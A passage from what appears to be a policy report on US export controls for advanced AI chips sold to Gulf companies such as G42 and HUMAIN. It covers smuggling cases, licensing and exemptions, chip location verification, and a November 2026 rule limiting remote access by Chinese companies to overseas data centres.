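A ban on Huawei equipment reduces the risk that a Chinese supplier's engineers or devices will have access to a site full of American chips, but it does not stop a Chinese customer from renting those chips. HUMAIN's separate undertaking not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers is more relevant to the second risk.

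### Do past ties predict future leakage?

Amin was once a vice president in the Huawei division that serves telephone companies, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin*. US officials still approved HUMAIN's chips. Careers in telecommunications often include a Chinese employer, and a former job is weak evidence of how someone will use an Nvidia server years later.

G42's old ties are more extensive, but not all of them are evidence of leakage. When G42 bought Huawei servers, technology moved from China to the UAE. Several of America's European allies had Huawei equipment in their networks too, and US officials pressed them to remove it mainly because they feared espionage. The ByteDance shares gave G42 a very small financial interest in a Chinese company's success.

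The BGI partnership is a better guide to the risk that Chinese organisations will gain access to G42's chips, because a research partner may need computing power and G42 has plenty. The missile allegation would be stronger evidence if it were confirmed, because it describes a transfer of sensitive technology to Huawei under G42's current chair and chief executive.

The counterargument is that G42 now has much to lose, whereas in 2022 it risked little by helping Huawei. It depends on American companies for chips, investment and software, and BIS can take away its exemption. Selling a few thousand accelerators to a Chinese buyer would put all of that at risk for a modest profit. This is a strong reason to doubt that G42 would openly resell chips, which investigators would have a fair chance of discovering. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a Chinese partner would use some computing time under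 another name, or that an engineer would informally help former colleagues, because no chips would go missing in either case.

The UAE's own conduct is another reason US officials might want inspections as well as promises. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that might have had a military purpose. Intelligence documents leaked in 2023 suggested that construction was continuing, according to Middle East Eye. This was a government project, and G42 had no reported part in it.

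None of the published allegations against G42 involves a restricted American chip reaching China or being used for a Chinese customer. The company's past ties to China justify closer checks than a company without them would need, but they do not establish that chips have leaked. The incentives have also changed enough since 2022 that the older record is an uncertain guide.

### Other companies in the same country

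G42's promises cover only G42. Alibaba was still expanding in Dubai after G42 had sold its Chinese shares, and the Saudi government was still discussing cooperation with Huawei after HUMAIN had promised to avoid Huawei's equipment. Neither company broke its promise by this, but the promises are not evidence of what a smaller Gulf cloud provider does with its chips.

Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and advises the president on national security, so his choice of American partners probably influences other Emirati companies that want government business. If he wanted to keep a Chinese relationship going, he could also do so through a company that had not promised to avoid such ties.

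The July 2026 rule mostly treats each company separately. The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user have approval, so G42 can't pass a server to an unapproved company in Dubai without a licence. Approval does not override the Entity List. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, gets looser treatment. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, and the notice attaches no condition about Chinese ties.

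## Export licences for Gulf buyers and the checks against resale to China

The best-documented routes for smuggling AI chips to China run through Southeast Asia or start with dealers in the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve alleged cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations, and none of the companies it names is Saudi or Emirati.

There is little public evidence that chips have been physically diverted to China through the Gulf. In January 2025 Reuters cited one unnamed person who said that organised smuggling ran through several countries, including the UAE. Official statements have mostly described a risk. In its July 2026 Federal Register notice on the UAE, BIS wrote that it worked with Emirati authorities to stop "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the country's transport links, but it did not describe a shipment of accelerators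 that had gone on to China. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the UAE's earlier position a mixed signal because a close security partner was "treated, on paper, like a serious diversion risk".

### The cases elsewhere

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, of selling $2.5 billion of its servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them to China. The indictment gives a figure for only some of the shipments to China, $510 million of servers that arrived in April and May 2025.

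On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case. It alleges that he used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The department also alleges that the group showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. Yih-Shyan Wally Liaw, an American defendant in the same case, is awaiting trial.

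Megaspeed had already attracted attention because it had imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that those chips went to China, because some may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre.

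Other cases are far smaller. In November 2025 US authorities arrested four men accused of sending Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand, Fortune (2025) reported. The next month, prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reported that this network wanted to smuggle around 7,000 chips. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

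Some Chinese-owned companies can get accelerators without smuggling them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. The headquarters rule applies only outside the United States, so it does not stop these companies from installing accelerators in California.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

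Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it for undetected smuggling. It assumes that the public cases cover about a quarter of the total, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Across that range, 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of anywhere from a million down to 125,000. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

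The other method starts with the market inside China and multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed roughly 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 chips.

The think tank CNAS (2025), whose work Epoch AI used for the second method, had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates share a method, so their agreement only modestly supports either one.

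The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026, but the December indictment connects Megaspeed with some of the Supermicro orders. If the same servers appear in both cases, the total is too high.

Comparing trade records is another way to check for resale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling or differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could explain the gap. None of these figures shows what share of any smuggling passes through the Gulf.

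### Why a large cluster is easier to count

Nvidia sells GB300s mainly in cabinets of 72, so 35,000 of them would fill about 486 cabinets. Just Security estimates that they would need a data centre of about 100 megawatts. An inspector can count the cabinets, compare the count with the purchase records and check whether the site's electricity use is consistent with it. If a tenth of the chips disappeared, about 49 cabinets would be missing or idle.

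Chips sold through dealers are harder to trace. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which would fit in a few dozen ordinary servers. The manufacturer may know only the first buyer, and the chips may pass through several more companies before anyone installs them. Officials who check later may have no data centre to inspect.

Size gives investigators two numbers to compare, though the Megaspeed allegations suggest it does not prevent diversion. The comparison can reveal missing hardware but not remote use.

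### A licence from application to inspection

The exporter, usually the chip designer or server maker, applies to BIS and identifies the chips, the recipient, the end users and the intended use. Commerce officials review the application with other departments. BIS estimates that an average application takes about half an hour to fill in. The decision can take much longer. President Trump announced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, but Commerce did not approve the chips for G42 and HUMAIN until 19 November.

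Just Security attributes the delay to concerns across the US government. Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges before approving sales, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's relationship with China.

The Commerce Department wrote in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain were both receiving "approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The plural "approvals" suggests one for each company, although the wording could also mean a shared total. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the figure as 35,000 each, which makes the combined ceiling 70,000. "Equivalent" means that a company could buy other models with the same total computing power.

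These approvals were much smaller than the public plans. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and HUMAIN had spoken of 600,000 over three years. ECFR reported permission for hundreds of thousands of chips a year, but this seems to describe the broader agreements between governments, because the known approvals are far smaller.

When Commerce announced the approvals, it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised that BIS would monitor compliance, but it was still discussing the requirements with the companies. The most specific public terms are HUMAIN's promises not to buy from Huawei or let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers. Neither Commerce nor the companies have published the rest, including how often the companies must report, whether inspectors may arrive unannounced, and which breaches would end an approval.

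The number of chips delivered is also unclear. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026 and that HUMAIN had received at least some chips in December 2025, but it gives no quantity for either.

In October 2026, HUMAIN announced a further plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 accelerators and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The first phase is due by the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly, that customer would use about 16,000 of them, leaving 11,000 for everyone else. The whole order would fit under the 2025 ceiling of 35,000 if HUMAIN had used less than a quarter of that allowance, but the company has not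 said whether it will rely on the 2025 approval or seek another.

### The UAE's new status

The UAE's move to Country Group A:5, which took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July, placed it alongside close American allies for many kinds of technology. For accelerators, however, BIS exempted only these buyers from licensing:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies, contractors or recipients of government grants
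- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that these buyers need neither a licence nor a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Until then, they need a licence for each purchase. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) therefore warns that some commercial companies may gain less than the headlines suggested.

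MGX is not on the list, so it still needs licences, despite BIS's favourable stance on its applications.

A purchaser or intermediary that only handles the order does not need approval, so an unlisted dealer can take part in a lawful sale to G42. This is ordinary commercial practice, but it means the exporter depends on the dealer's honesty for one stage of the journey.

The security and reporting conditions in earlier licences, including limits on remote use from China, no longer apply to the exempt buyers. BIS can still investigate diversion, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But it no longer receives an application before each sale to them, so it cannot refuse the next licence. Its strongest remaining threat against G42 is to end the exemption.

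### The reasons for the change

BIS gave several reasons: the UAE's designation as a US Major Defense Partner in 2024, its support for American interests in the war with Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the May 2025 technology agreement and the UAE's own export controls. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the Emirati ambassador had similarly attributed the 2025 approval to sustained work between the two governments and the confidence behind their cooperation.

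Critics suspect that private interests also played a part. Just Security suggests that Sheikh Tahnoun's cryptocurrency investment with the Trump family "may also have helped", but presents no evidence that anyone exchanged chips for the investment. It also offers more conventional explanations, such as a wish to reward the UAE for its support against Iran and to revive stalled investments. The official reasons would be enough to explain closer relations, but they do not explain why BIS gave up the security conditions without a visible new commitment on China.

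The change may also lead other countries to seek similar treatment. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the UAE's new status, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had described the 2025 approvals as a precedent for AI agreements.

### The same order from G42 and HUMAIN

Suppose G42 and HUMAIN each order 5,000 GB300s in December 2026 for data centres in their own countries. Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4, so the two orders follow different rules.

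| | G42, in the UAE | HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the order | No licence if every end user has approval | BIS licence, either new or with unused quantity |
| Special conditions | None from a licence | Security and reporting conditions |
| Delivery in May 2027 | Licence needed if the exemption has lapsed | Licence needed |
| Transfer to a Chinese company's local branch | Licence needed | Licence needed |

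G42's exemption covers shipments rather than orders, so a server that leaves the United States after 6 April 2027 would need a licence if G42 had lost its status by then. G42 would also need a licence to send any of the chips to HUMAIN, since that would be a re-export to Saudi Arabia.

### Inspections and reports

An inspection is the most direct check on resale, but it can fail if the owner has time to prepare. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to the House science committee in 2025, described smugglers who had deceived inspectors with substitute equipment after learning of a visit. The replica servers in the Supermicro indictment are an alleged example of this. Inspectors are harder to deceive if they give short notice and check that the machines work and that their electronic identities match the sales records.

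Reports from the buyer cost less and can cover every site, but they depend on the buyer's honesty. They are most useful when BIS can check them against evidence the buyer does not control, such as the manufacturer's delivery records or requests for repairs.

Manufacturers can also check their customers. ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 fifteen security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to pay more attention to end-use checks in the Gulf after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

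### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. The computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If a chip replies to a computer in Riyadh within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 6,800 kilometres from Riyadh, so a reply from there would take at least 68 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The chip must also sign its reply with a secure digital signature, so that another device cannot answer in its place. A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so someone must find out why there was no answer.

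The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory, though not necessarily through location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options from which the Commerce Department would choose: facility inspections, company statements and location signals.

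The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

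Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions only "periodic" inspections, which an owner might be able to predict. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also criticises the one-year deadline for Commerce to impose the requirement. Both objections are reasonable, although Commerce could choose unannounced visits and act sooner.

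The March version covers chips sent to any foreign country, whether or not the buyer needs a licence, so it would restore a check on G42 and the other exempt buyers in the UAE. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that on 8 December 2026 the House included the bill and two others on exports of chips and chipmaking machines in its annual defence legislation, and that Congress was on course to pass the package within days. If the one-year deadline survives, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement, about six months after HUMAIN plans to begin its large deployments.

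## Renting Gulf chips from China and the US rule of November 2026

A location check can confirm that an AI chip is in Riyadh, but not whether the person using it is in Hangzhou. Until 19 November 2026, US export rules mostly allowed a Chinese company to rent such a chip over the internet, even if it could not have bought it without a licence. Section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect on that date, requires a licence for chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies on a large scale.

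### How a company trains a model on rented chips

A cloud customer can rent one server by the hour through a website, or sign a contract of a year or more for a whole cluster to train a large model. The customer's engineers log in from their own offices, copy their data to the cluster, start the training program and download the finished weights.

Distance is not much of an obstacle to training a model on rented chips in the Gulf. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which at about four bytes per token is 59 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry that from Hangzhou to Riyadh in about 13 hours and bring the trained model's weights back in less than ten minutes. Video takes up far more space, but data can also be carried by hand. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full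 of hard drives to train a model on about 300 Nvidia servers that their employer had rented there.

A Chinese company could also run a trained model in the Gulf for users in China. Data takes at least 68 milliseconds to travel from Riyadh to Shenzhen and back, which is short compared with the time a chatbot takes to write an answer.

### Why the export rules left out cloud services

US export rules apply when someone ships an item or passes on software or technology. In January 2009 BIS advised that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download it or obtain its code.

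The 2009 opinion came thirteen years before the chip controls and left a large gap in them. After November 2023, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent thousands of them from a Singaporean company in the same building.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had narrowed this gap. In May 2025 it warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies, but only if the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China called for customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Chinese companies could still rent chips outside China for ordinary commercial use.

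The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would address rental directly by giving BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items. The November rule does not depend on that bill. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so the rule regulates the supply of chips to a data centre, not the cloud service.

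### Chinese companies and American chips in South-East Asia

One of the most detailed public cases is in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre there. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the servers, 32 GB200 cabinets, for about $100 million. The arrangement seems to have been lawful at the time, as long as INF Tech was not working for China's military or intelligence services.

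Larger companies have done the same. The Financial Times reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, usually under leases with non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China.

Universities have also rented chips, on a much smaller scale. In August 2024 Reuters found procurement documents showing that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when estimating its own training costs, that would buy 14,000 hours, or half a percent of the GPU time used to train DeepSeek-V3.

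The most contentious case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider whose missing chips feature in the smuggling investigations. It split from a Chinese games company, 7Road, in 2023 and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion of deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, and that Megaspeed was running the kind of commercial cloud US rules allowed.

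*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. He and Nvidia's general counsel have agreed to appear before three House committees. Commerce issued the remote access rule within days of his resignation, but the scandal was not the only reason for it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long awaited and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. The Information also reports that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

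Megaspeed is suspected of sending servers to China without a licence, which would be illegal, and of renting chips in Malaysia or Indonesia to Chinese customers. The renting alone was probably legal, unless a Chinese parent company controlled Megaspeed, because the headquarters rule would then have applied to its purchases.

None of these confirmed cases is in the Gulf. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that licences for companies like G42 were contentious partly because officials worried that the companies might serve Chinese customers, but she does not identify any such customer. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody in China has rented Gulf chips, because cloud contracts are private and, where no licence condition prohibited the rental, neither side had any reason to report it.

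### What section 744.24 requires

The regulation is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS considers changes. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no stated presumption of approval or denial.

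The data centre's location matters less than the customer's headquarters. Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's text applies to data centres "wherever located". A licence is still needed only when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. The rule therefore does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that has never left Virginia.

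Suppose an American manufacturer sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Madrid. If the manufacturer knows that the operator has promised them all to Tencent, it needs a licence before shipping them. If the operator instead signs the contract with Tencent a year later, the operator needs the licence, because the new use counts as an in-country transfer.

Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs of a Chinese parent company. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Morrison Foerster explains that they also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. A server assembled in Taiwan is still covered if it contains controlled American chips.

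The licence requirement applies when access exceeds 12 million TPP at one site or across linked data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them pool their computing, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A Saudi provider that rented a Chinese company 400 H100s in Riyadh and 400 in Dammam would exceed the threshold only if the two sites were linked. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, and identifies the method of adding up sites as a key issue for comments.

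The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or videos to show a person and which BIS considers less of a threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the access only for such systems, and reporting requirements apply. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations. It could also be hard to police, because the same accelerators can train a language model and a provider does not normally examine its customers' programs.

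Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests the US is more likely to restrict their next shipment of chips than to fine them immediately for using the chips they have.

### How much computing the threshold allows

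An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A Chinese company could therefore use 757 H100s in one data centre without triggering the requirement. If the GH200 has the same TPP, that is about 27 percent of KAUST's Shaheen III.

The GB300 needs more care. Nvidia rates it at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 40,000. But it is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, at 15,000 trillion operations a second, and BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest result:

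15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

The threshold equals exactly 200 GB300s, so two full cabinets of 72 fall below it and three exceed it.

| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia have a combined TPP of about 92 million, almost eight times the threshold. If the contract is still running, the data centre probably needs a licence by February.

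The threshold measures computing capacity, regardless of how long a company uses it. A company that rented 800 H100s for one afternoon would exceed the limit. A company with 757 could match DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 153 days, if it used them as efficiently as DeepSeek did, and then start another model. Training xAI's Grok 4 on 757 H100s would take more than 50 years. The rule still allows a company to train a good mid-sized model over several months, but it makes frontier training impractical at a single site without a licence.

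Newer chips make the limit tighter for some customers. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers. At that bit length, 200 GB300s match only about 505 H100s, and the same training run would take about 230 days. A company limited to 12 million TPP would do better with the older chips, because BIS counts the GB300's 4-bit speed whether or not the customer can use it.

BIS also needs to clarify whether each Chinese customer has a separate allowance. Its summary refers to the computing that a data centre supplies to "companies", and the plural suggests a combined total. If so, a provider with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each using 100 H100s, would need a licence. BIS's later explanation refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately. A cautious provider would add up the computing used by all its Chinese customers.

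### Four users in the Gulf

BytePlus, ByteDance's business cloud arm, is the closest thing to a current example in Saudi Arabia, because it offers its service through the data centres of the Saudi operator Mobily. BytePlus clearly counts as a Chinese company because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. Mobily would need a licence under section 744.24 to give BytePlus access to 1,000 H100s. It would not need that licence for 500, but it would still need one to import the chips into Saudi Arabia, and the import licence could have stricter conditions.

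BytePlus plans to resell computing to Saudi media and gaming companies, so the final users would be Saudi. But Mobily would still be giving a Chinese company access to the machines, and the rule covers direct and indirect access "to or for" such a company, so all of the computing probably counts. BytePlus could qualify for the exemption if its service used the chips only to recommend products or videos, but not if the service also trained game characters or language models.

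A Chinese company that rented from G42 would be subject to the same threshold. G42 could offer it two cabinets of GB300s without a licence under section 744.24, but would need one before offering a third. The threshold is the same for a private software company and for Huawei. BIS's Entity List stops Huawei from receiving American chips, but BIS's old view of cloud services did not count renting chips as receiving them. A small rental to Huawei may therefore still fall outside this rule, though G42 would risk damaging its relationship with Washington and breaking its promises on Chinese technology.

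It is less certain whether the rule covers a Chinese university that works with KAUST. BIS's summary of the control refers to companies, which would not normally include the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. But its explanation extends the requirement to any "entity headquartered in" a D:5 country, which would include a university. Law firms also describe the rule differently, with Morrison Foerster referring to companies and Wiley to an entity. BIS could settle the question with a one-line definition, and KAUST would have good reason to ask for one before the comment period ends.

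The answer would make little difference at the usual scale of academic work. The 24 A100s that KAUST and its Shenzhen partners used for the first stage of AceGPT, their Arabic language model, have about 120,000 TPP in total, or one percent of the threshold. A user at Shaheen III's standard limit of 64 GPUs can use about 8 percent of it. Twelve such users working for Chinese institutions at the same time would exceed the threshold, if BIS counts universities and adds their use together. KAUST's export licence may restrict these users long before they reach it.

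A Chinese postdoctoral researcher employed by KAUST is the clearest of the four cases. The rule depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, not on a person's citizenship, and KAUST is a Saudi institution. She could use any number of chips for her KAUST work without triggering section 744.24. If she ran jobs for a company in Shenzhen, the company would have indirect access and its share would count. A visiting researcher still on the payroll of a Chinese laboratory would be harder to classify, because the same experiment might serve both employers.

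### The rule and the UAE's licence-free buyers

The July 2026 exemption ended the licence conditions through which BIS could limit Chinese use of chips held by G42 and the other approved buyers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system would leave no room for debate within the administration. For about four months, until 19 November, no licence condition or general rule limited these buyers' ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese customers. The buyers may still have had other commitments to Washington or to their American partners.

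Section 744.24 restores part of the control. The July exemption removed a licence requirement based on the chips' destination, but the November requirement is based on their use and applies worldwide. G42's exemption therefore most likely does not cover supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft, Amazon and the other American companies on the UAE list. The November rule also exempts American companies, but only for shipments to the five countries, including Malaysia, where it added a licence requirement.

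The new control is weaker than a strict licence condition in two ways. A condition can ban all remote use from China, even of a single chip, whereas the rule covers only use above the threshold. A licence application also lets BIS ask about customers before the chips leave the United States. An exempt buyer doesn't face those questions unless it decides that its Chinese business is large enough to need a licence.

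Other Emirati buyers are subject to both controls. The UAE's better status does not by itself exempt AI chips from licensing, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. A small cloud provider in Dubai may therefore face tighter limits on Chinese customers than G42 does, although G42 has far more computing power to rent out.

BIS can also put pressure on the UAE. It wrote in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE gained its favoured status only in July and would have much to lose from a public case involving G42, so its government has a reason to supervise the country's cloud providers even where BIS does not.

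### Disputes over the rule

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step against loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". A loophole is normally something the law allows, but whether the law allowed these rentals is now in dispute.

Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. A provider that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong defence if BIS now accused it of renting out chips illegally. The defence would be weaker if the provider had accepted a licence that prohibited Chinese users, or had misled its supplier about who would use the chips. This matters to Gulf companies because many of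 their chips arrived under licences with unpublished conditions.

The rule has also drawn criticism over who wrote it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS will have to interpret and enforce wording that other officials chose, including the loose use of "companies" and "entity".

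Enforcement will depend heavily on identifying the customer. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in a third country whose ownership records do not mention China. The rule covers such indirect access, but the provider breaks it only if it knows, or has good reason to know, whom the computing is for. Ownership checks may fail if the intermediary is independent of the developer and only resells computing time. Payment records and login locations can help, as can job sizes, because few small trading companies need hundreds of accelerators for months.

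BIS also cannot easily judge how well the rule works. It gave no figure for how much computing power restricted users had obtained through overseas data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without a starting figure, a fall in reported rentals could mean that Chinese companies had stopped renting or had become better at hiding it.

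Cloud providers will bear most of the immediate cost. They must investigate who owns their customers, track how much computing each customer can use and decide whether their sites are linked. Some will turn Chinese customers away to avoid these checks. Renting out 757 H100s all year at $2 per GPU-hour would bring in about $13 million. A provider can therefore still earn some money from Chinese customers without a licence, but not enough to pay for a large data centre.

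Nvidia has reportedly set its own limits on the share of revenue that some cloud customers may earn from Chinese clients. Unlike a computing limit, a revenue limit allows larger providers to rent out more chips. A hypothetical provider with $1 billion in annual sales and a 10 percent limit could rent about 5,700 H100s to Chinese companies all year at the same price, more than seven times the BIS threshold of 12 million TPP. A small provider might reach its revenue limit long before that threshold.

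On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, EconoTimes reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. If Beijing penalised foreign cloud providers for turning away Chinese customers, Gulf companies that do business in both China and the United States could face penalties from either government.

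## How much computing power the Gulf could give China, and the dispute over selling there

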